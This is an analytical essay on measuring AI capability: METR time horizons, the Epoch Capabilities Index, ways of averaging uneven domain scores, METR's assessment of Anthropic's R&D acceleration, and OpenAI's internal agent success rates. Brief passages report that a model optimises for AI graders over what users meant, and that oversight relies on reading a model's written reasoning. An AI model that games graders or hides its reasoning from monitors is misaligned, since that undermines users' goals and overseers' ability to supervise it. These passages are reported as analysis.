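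METR concluded from the change that evaluators need to define the distribution of tasks on which they want to measure performance. This matters even more when comparing domains. An evaluator could make AI systems look far better at mathematics than at programming, or the reverse, by choosing textbook exercises for one and unfinished research problems for the other.

### Answering without written reasoning

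A model's horizon also depends on whether it can reason in writing before it answers, as current models usually do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures performance without this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, on 43 benchmarks from different domains. It estimates that leading models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% horizon of about three minutes without a chain of thought, and that this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

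Working backwards from three minutes at that rate gives about 1.4 seconds in 2019, close to METR's figure of two seconds for GPT-2. By early 2026, METR's horizons had doubled more than 14 times, to 12 hours, while the horizon for unwritten reasoning had doubled about seven times. Written reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because the tasks are different and METR's agents can also run programs and look things up. But the comparison suggests that much of the growth in horizons depends on models being able to work step by step and keep a record of what they have done.

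The researchers wanted this figure because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning, and a model that could plan for hours without writing anything down would be much harder to supervise. For ordinary uses, the three-minute horizon matters mainly when someone needs an immediate answer.

### Tasks that need judgement

Good work is hard to define on some of the tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. On the evaluation design task, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people on another task, grading philosophical arguments.

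Yet the same article reports that METR now rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's bar for acceptable work without being worth running. For example, it may add nothing to similar evaluations that already exist. But Newsroom America doesn't explain what the bar is, how many designs the staff scored or whether both statements cover the same models. The safest reading is that AI-designed evaluations have improved a lot in a year, but METR has not yet found one it wants to use.

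The article also gives no figures for the philosophical arguments. It would help to know how the evaluators decided which grades were right, since philosophers often disagree about whether an argument is good. If the standard was the average opinion of several experts, a single expert would also fall short of it, and it would be natural to compare a model's shortfall with that expert's. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the reliability of agents, welcomed the more creative tasks and told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised models fell short on them.

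Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar contrast in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, though he reports that most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

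### Training on work that a program can check

The most common explanation for these differences is that developers can train models best on tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can score millions of attempts at a maths problem, but it can't easily tell whether a new research direction is good, which even the researchers may not know for a year.

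Some evidence fits this well. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists the gains that followed the introduction of models trained in this way. Between the start of 2025 and October, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. But all of the paper's benchmark examples have answers that are easy to check, so they can't show that progress was slower on work that is harder to check.

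Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find a speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models write machine learning programs for unusual data sets without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on that set-up. It also warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

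A program can score WeirdML as easily as it scores other programming tests. If progress on WeirdML really didn't speed up, then the speed of progress depends on whether developers trained on similar tasks, not just on whether they could have. Computer use suggests the same, because a script can check whether an agent has changed a setting or filled in a form, yet time horizons on computer use in 2025 were still a tiny fraction of those in programming.

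A METR study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests shows how training on automatic scores might shape a model. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also flagged more basic functional errors in its work. With Claude Opus 4, the complaints shifted towards code quality, which is mainly what Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved. The qualities that tests miss therefore improved later than test scores did. It is hard to say why, because developers also train models on human preferences and on grades from other models.

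Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because their designers need to judge success mechanically. Checkable tasks are easy both to train on and to measure, so evaluators have years of results for them and very few for other tasks. Checkable tasks would therefore dominate charts of AI progress even if models were improving equally fast at everything.

I expect that automatic checking explains part of the pattern. But models probably don't improve only at what a program can grade, because their work on evaluation design went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in one year.

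### Feedback and context during the task

A model may also do better when it gets quick feedback while it works. Programmers and agents who run a test learn within seconds whether a change worked. Without such a test, as in METR's hidden-function tasks, agents struggle to tell whether they are right. Someone choosing a research direction has the same difficulty over a much longer period.

Quick feedback isn't enough on its own, though. It lets an agent check whether an idea worked, but the agent still has to come up with ideas to try. Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun could time their attempts as often as they liked, but each further gain was harder to get than the last.

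Missing context helps explain why agents do worse in real jobs than on self-contained tests. On METR's own software issues, models performed more like outside contractors than like maintainers, so an agent can look weak compared with an experienced employee but normal compared with a newcomer. Missing context doesn't explain why agents do better at self-contained programming tasks than at self-contained computer tasks.

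Models may have trouble designing evaluations partly because they lack context that METR's researchers have, such as which evaluations already exist and what METR needs next. Missing context is less likely to explain their trouble with philosophical arguments, if the text contained everything a grader needed. Giving models METR's internal notes before they design an evaluation, and giving outside researchers the same task without the notes, would separate the effects of context and judgement.

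### Whether messy tasks improve more slowly

Kwa and colleagues used 16 messiness factors that cover several of these features. Each factor is a yes-or-no question about a task, so a task can score from 0 to 16. The factors include whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the worker has to seek out information and whether the task lacks a way to check the result.

Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems started out worse at messy tasks but didn't improve more slowly on them than on less messy ones. They also found no sign that progress on the messier half had levelled off.

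Starting with a lower success rate on messy tasks can still mean a long delay. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tidy tasks of a certain length and 23% of messy ones. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.41 each time task length doubles, the agent's time horizon on messy tasks is about an eighth as long as on tidy ones, or three doublings behind. At one doubling every 131 days, its horizon on messy tasks would take about 13 months to reach its current horizon on tidy ones.

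The time horizon can grow faster on messy tasks even when success rates rise equally and look like parallel lines on a chart. If the curves relating success to task length have the same slope, going from 10% to 30% on messy tasks takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, while going from 40% to 60% on cleaner tasks takes only two.

The main weakness of this result is that even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result therefore doesn't show what happens in the upper half of the scale.

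Witkin bases this objection on the paper's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Every task had to be scorable by a program, which limits how open-ended it can be. None involved working with or against other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized a single mistake. He is right that these differences make the horizons a poor guide to real jobs, but they don't show that progress on real jobs is slower. A feature can make a task harder by the same amount for every generation of models.

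Scores rose more slowly when based on the maintainers' reviews, which is some evidence of slower progress. But this evidence is statistically weak and comes from only five models, all working on the same kind of problem.

To settle the question, evaluators would need to give the same messy tasks to several generations of models and use graders who don't know which model did the work. METR's evaluation design task is a start, but a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar can't be converted into a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

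## Combining uneven results into one number

The simplest way to combine results from many domains is to average a model's benchmark scores, but that only works if every model was tested on the same benchmarks. Otherwise, an old model tested only on easy benchmarks could have a higher average than a new one tested only on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together.

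### Ability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, between 0 and 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. The curve has the same S shape as the one METR fits to get a time horizon, but the difficulties come from AI systems' scores, so the method doesn't require timing people. An AI system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

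The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, the test with unusual data sets on which Epoch found no speed-up, with ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
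| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates two models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

### Linking old and new models

Two models that share no tests can still be compared if other models connect their tests. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. The logarithm of the odds is 1.27 at 78% and −1.45 at 19%. Dividing by the slope puts GPT-5 mini 12.7 points above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME and 14.5 points below that of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is about 27 points harder. A model that scores 50% on FrontierMath would then rate about 27 points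 higher than one that scores 50% on OTIS Mock AIME, even if neither had taken the other's test.

If GPT-5 mini had scored 88% on the easier test instead of 78%, the gap would grow to 34 points. Changes near 0% or 100% matter even more, because a tiny change in score there corresponds to a large change in capability. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Most tests also share many models with other tests, so one odd result usually matters much less than in this example. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible pairings.

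The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

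Epoch now stretches and shifts the finished scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale is a separate question.

### The frontier's score and pace

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's table, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were within a point of it, so the order of the three could easily be wrong. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166, 16 points more than GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier.

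That matches the recent trend. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. At 14 points a year, the interval around Fable 5's score covers between five and six months of progress.

The date of the speed-up depends on the method used to find it. Epoch AI also searched for when the best score began to rise faster, and found that its growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. Ho and colleagues found the same month in their search.

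Scores can change without anyone retesting a model, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale whenever it adds results. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points in one of Epoch's tables and 153.1 in another. The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because they use each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions.

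### How much one number captures

A single capability score predicts benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The model was fitted using these same scores, so its predictions would probably be somewhat less accurate on new benchmarks.

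The errors have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same pattern in 2025 using principal components analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains. According to Ho and colleagues, two combinations explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths, as Claude models often were.

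Epoch AI has since added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch explains that if a model scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall, its mathematics results are those expected of a model with a general score of 160, but weaker results elsewhere lower its own general score to 155.

Epoch scales all these indices to the same general level, so they measure a model's unevenness relative to other AI systems, not to people. They can show that one model is better at maths than its rivals, but not that AI systems in general are better at maths than at office work. If every model did badly at office work, the method would treat office benchmarks as difficult, and no model would look uneven.

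The strong common factor also doesn't show that models will do equally well on untested work. Models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so scores on any two benchmarks tend to rise together from one generation to the next, even if the skills behind them are unrelated. Comparing models released around the same time removes most of that effect, and their ranking can then change between domains, as it does for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

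The available benchmarks aren't a random sample of work. Ho and colleagues think the ones they used lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful tasks. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which raises scores on all of them together without necessarily improving anything else. A benchmark whose scores barely rise between model generations gets a shallow slope, so it has little influence on a model's capability score. The index could therefore keep rising at its usual pace even if models were making no progress on some kind of work.

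### Which average to use

When every model has a score in every domain, an evaluator can average the scores directly in several ways. Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of tasks in each of three domains, while another succeeds on 95%, 80% and 5%.

| Average | Formula for three scores | 60, 60, 60 | 95, 80, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (a + b + c) / 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | (a × b × c)^(1/3) | 60 | 34 |
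| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c) | 60 | 13 |

Each average is useful for a different practical question. If an employer assigns separate tasks equally often from each domain, both agents complete 60% of them, which is the arithmetic mean.

If a job needs one task from each domain and fails when any of them fails, the even agent completes 0.6³, or 22%, of jobs, and the uneven agent completes 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 4%. The geometric mean ranks agents in the same order as these products.

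The harmonic mean fits an employer who pays for every attempt and reruns each task until it succeeds. The even agent needs five attempts on average to finish one task in each domain. The uneven agent needs about 22, and 20 of those are in its weakest domain. (This assumes that a failed task can succeed on another run, which is often untrue.)

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses an arithmetic mean. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models in ten areas taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% in total but 0% for storing new long-term memories. An arithmetic mean lets a model make up for a zero in one area by doing better in others, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such a serious gap.

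Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), proposes to penalise weak domains. The proposal uses the generalised mean of n scores,

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

which is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Instead of picking one value of p, Fourati averages the results over the whole range. The scores 95, 80 and 5 then give about 35. GPT-5's 57% falls to about 24%.

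Penalising uneven scores makes sense if general intelligence requires at least some ability in every area, but it makes the result very sensitive to scores near zero. An agent that scores 60 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has a geometric mean of 0. Raising the tenth score to 1 raises the mean to about 40, although the agent can hardly do anything new. The penalty also makes the choice of tests matter more. A score of 5 may reflect a weak model or an unusually hard test, and swapping in an easier test could raise the penalised average a lot.

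Fourati's measure also combines how good a model is with how uneven it is. A model that scored 24% in every area would get the same result as GPT-5, although the two would be useful for very different things. Anyone who wants to know how uneven a model is needs a separate measure.

### Measuring the spread

Time horizons suit this purpose better than percentages, because they have the same unit in every domain. As an illustration, suppose that an agent has horizons of eight hours, two hours, 15 minutes and two minutes in four domains. Their geometric mean, G, is 36 minutes. A plain measure of spread is the standard deviation of the horizons in doublings,

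s = √(Σ (log₂ hᵢ − log₂ G)² / n),

where hᵢ is the horizon in domain i and n is the number of domains. Here s is 3 doublings, so a typical domain is about eight times above or below the mean. If every horizon doubled, G would double and s would stay the same, which separates general progress from a change in unevenness.

If the human times in each domain are typically off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, even an agent equally capable in every domain would show a spread of about 1.2 doublings. The squares of the two spreads add, so an agent with a measured spread of 3 doublings would have a true spread closer to √(3² − 1.2²), or about 2.7 doublings. That correction is small, but it would reduce a measured spread of 1.5 doublings to 0.9.

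The choice of domains matters much more. Leaving out the two-minute domain raises the geometric mean from 36 to 95 minutes and reduces the spread from three doublings to two. A company could make its agent look both more capable and more even by leaving out the domains where the agent performs worst.

A spread also doesn't show where the agent is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten separate scores show this, and a list of horizons by domain would too. An employer choosing an agent for a particular job needs that list more than any summary of it. The mean and spread are easier to follow when tracking progress over several years, but the lowest horizon should appear beside them, because an agent's weakest domain may limit its performance on a job that needs every domain.

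### What rests on Anthropic's index

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It uses a capability index to support its conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

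The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added its own benchmarks. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

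METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other ways of analysing the data give different estimates.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
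| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval doesn't cover the full range of estimates from alternative analyses. The lowest is 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the wider comparison could instead be misleading. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the index.

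Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. They matter to a dispute about the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

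A jump and a change of pace can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data quite well. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, so that researchers had time to benefit from the new model, made the later line 1.69 times as steep. The user suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate, but acknowledges that the pattern could be noise.

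These readings nearly agree about today's models but lead to different forecasts. On the redrawn graphs, METR's trend rises by about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If only the slope changed, the next year should add about 29 points. If there was a jump and the slope also rose to 1.63 times the old one, it should add about 25. If there was only a jump, it should add about 15, and the claim that Anthropic is now moving twice as fast would be wrong.

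Ho and colleagues ran their own search for accelerations on simulated data that contained none, and still found one 38% of the time on average. METR's analysis is different, so that error rate doesn't apply to it directly, but the result is a further reason for caution. According to Infobae, METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any acceleration measured against that period, and that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement.

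METR had other evidence, including interviews with about 15 employees and data on the computing power used for training. It is confident that faster growth in that computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the index, which they can't recalculate without the internal benchmarks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

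Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy for managing the risks of its models. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and of where it stands against that policy.

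## How well test results predict real work

METR's time horizons and the capability indices come mostly from tasks with full instructions and a way to check the answer, which real work often lacks. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them.

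### Success rates inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These tasks come from researchers' everyday use of coding agents. In the September report that introduced the measure, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

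OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could matter a lot if there are many of them. For example, if 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The two reports also treat human help differently. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. According to Naam, OpenAI updated its method between the reports, so figures from one can't be compared with figures from the other.

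Success also varies widely by activity. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Activity | Tasks completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
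| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The range is narrower for broad categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

The overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If mᵢ is the share of tasks of kind i, and sᵢ is the agent's success rate on them, then

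overall success rate = Σ mᵢsᵢ.

Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 70% on one kind of task and 15% on another. If the easier kind grows from about 14% to 56% of all tasks, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. OpenAI's September report found that agents' use for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two activities in the table with the highest success rates, had grown especially noticeably since January, which would tend to raise the overall rate. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower it. The published figures don't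 show which effect was larger.

The 46% also leaves out work that researchers kept for themselves. High-level planning, for example, was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced in August. Anthropic estimates how much of its whole AI research and development effort Claude leads, weighting tasks by human working time, so its percentage can't be converted into OpenAI's or the reverse. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's estimate, which relies partly on ratings by Claude itself, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026).

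### Turning the success rates into horizons

METR's logistic curve can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation needs a typical length for each group of tasks, and the geometric midpoint can serve as one. It is 170 minutes for tasks of two to four hours and 339 minutes for tasks of four to eight hours, which is one doubling before rounding.

In October, the log odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one. This gives a slope of 0.46 per doubling, close to the 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's original fit. The curve reaches 50% at 133 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes, three doublings lower. The same calculation for March gives these results.

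| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizons are fairly close to the task lengths that OpenAI measured, but estimating the 80% horizons requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks. The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, and that rounding alone means the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October.

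This curve also gives agents only a 17% chance of completing a three-day task (24 working hours) on their own. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so the announcement is compatible with the 17% figure, but it is a poor guide to how well agents work alone.

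### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark-based time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

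Naam first raised the success rates for OpenAI to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so his horizon would be below 16 minutes without this adjustment. The curve fitted above gives 16 minutes with no adjustment, which suggests that agents fail short tasks more often than one would expect from their record on long tasks. Naam mentions no similar adjustment for Google, so the two companies' figures may not be comparable.

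He then needs a benchmark horizon to compare them with. METR has not published horizons for the newest models, so he estimates them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models that METR has tested, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. If a model with an ECI score of E₀ has a horizon of T₀, the estimate for a model with a score of E is

T = T₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5).

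A model that scores ten points higher than another should therefore have a time horizon four times as long. This rule fits METR's trend well. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, horizons would double every 130 days, compared with every 131 days in METR's trend for models released since 2023.

Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the real-work horizon for OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long for Google's. Multiplying the real-work horizons by these ratios gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Google's ratio is larger because its real-work horizon is shorter than OpenAI's by a greater proportion than its benchmark horizon is.

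Some other part of this estimate is probably weaker than the rule that horizons double every five ECI points. Naam's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and the 8.8-hour figure extrapolates 5.7 ECI points from there. OpenAI's ratio would be 40 if a doubling took four points and 29 if it took six.

The starting point matters more. Metavert lists an 80% horizon of about three hours for the early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. Starting from either end of that interval and adding the same 5.7 points would give a ratio of 13 or 55, so the gap is large even at the lower end.

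Naam also compares the real-work figures with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He concludes that the scenario's original time horizons are more than 100 times too long for real research tasks. He acknowledges that AI 2027 based them on tasks like METR's and warned that real tasks might be very different.

### What could explain the gap

METR's task lengths reflect how long tasks take contractors who are new to the code, whereas an OpenAI researcher usually knows the project. In METR's own small comparison, contractors took roughly five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe an experienced member of the team, 16 minutes of that person's work could equal 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

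Naam accepts that context could explain up to a tenfold difference in task length, but argues that a large gap would remain. OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the estimated time "a human would take", without specifying whether that person already knows the project. If the estimates already assume someone new to the project, context explains none of the difference.

The estimates may also be wrong. If a model produced them, it may have missed time that people spent on ideas that failed. METR had to multiply Claude Opus 4.6's estimates of the work behind NanoGPT records by 1.58 to match what contributors reported. An error of that size at OpenAI, combined with a tenfold effect of context, would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about two. Both of these adjustments come from other projects, so the calculation shows only that ordinary measurement problems could explain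 most of the gap.

Random errors in task length would also lower the measured 80% horizon. They put some short tasks in the longer group and some long tasks in the shorter one, which makes the groups' success rates look more alike and flattens the curve. If the true slope were 0.6 per doubling instead of 0.46, and the 50% horizon stayed at 133 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes instead of 16.

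Impossible requests have a similar effect. If a share u of the requests can't be completed by anyone, then

measured success rate = (1 − u) × success rate on possible tasks.

When a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones has a measured success rate of 72%. The October curve reaches 72% at 32 minutes, twice its 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80% on the full set. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, so his 16-minute figure depends on how many failures he attributed to the request or the tools.

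Failed tasks could also count more than once. Suppose an agent can do half of the tasks it receives, and researchers give it each of the other tasks twice, in separate sessions. If every session counts as a separate task, the success rate falls from 50% to 33%. METR avoids this by fixing the number of runs per task in advance.

Some differences make real work look easier than it is. Researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail. The classifier may also accept work that a colleague would reject, just as automatic tests accept code that maintainers would not merge. If so, Naam's 16 minutes is too long for research work as a whole.

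The gap is also smaller at the lower success threshold of 50%. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 17 hours. Extending it by the same 5.7 ECI points gives about 37 hours, within Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. The October curve gives 133 minutes, so the gap at 50% is about 17-fold, half as large as Naam's. If 50% horizons also follow the five-point rule, this suggests that much of Naam's gap comes from agents being less dependable on short real tasks than on short benchmark tasks.

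### Success with some human help

Measuring only what agents do alone also leaves out much of their usefulness. If people still stepped in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, agents that could get help succeeded on more than 70% of all tasks of that length, compared with 35% alone. If the slope is unchanged, going from 35% to 70% is equivalent to making the horizon about nine times as long.

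This assisted horizon can't simply replace Naam's figure, because METR's agents work without human help. But METR's agents also start with complete instructions, while a researcher may explain a task gradually, so a researcher who adds a missing detail isn't necessarily correcting the agent's mistake. Other researchers may step in only because they are watching, when the agent would have recovered by itself.

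METR acknowledged this limit in its January 2026 note on time horizons. It says that none of its tasks involve a conversation with a human, so there is no right answer to whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who works entirely alone. It adds that all the tasks in its main collection are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration.

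This answers part of Naam's objection, since METR never claimed to measure how agents work with colleagues. But it supports his advice against using the chart to predict when agents will be able to do whole research jobs.

### Whether the gap is growing

A constant 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would matter less for forecasts than it might seem. The gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, agents' real-work horizons would reach today's benchmark horizons in about 22 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. The evidence is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

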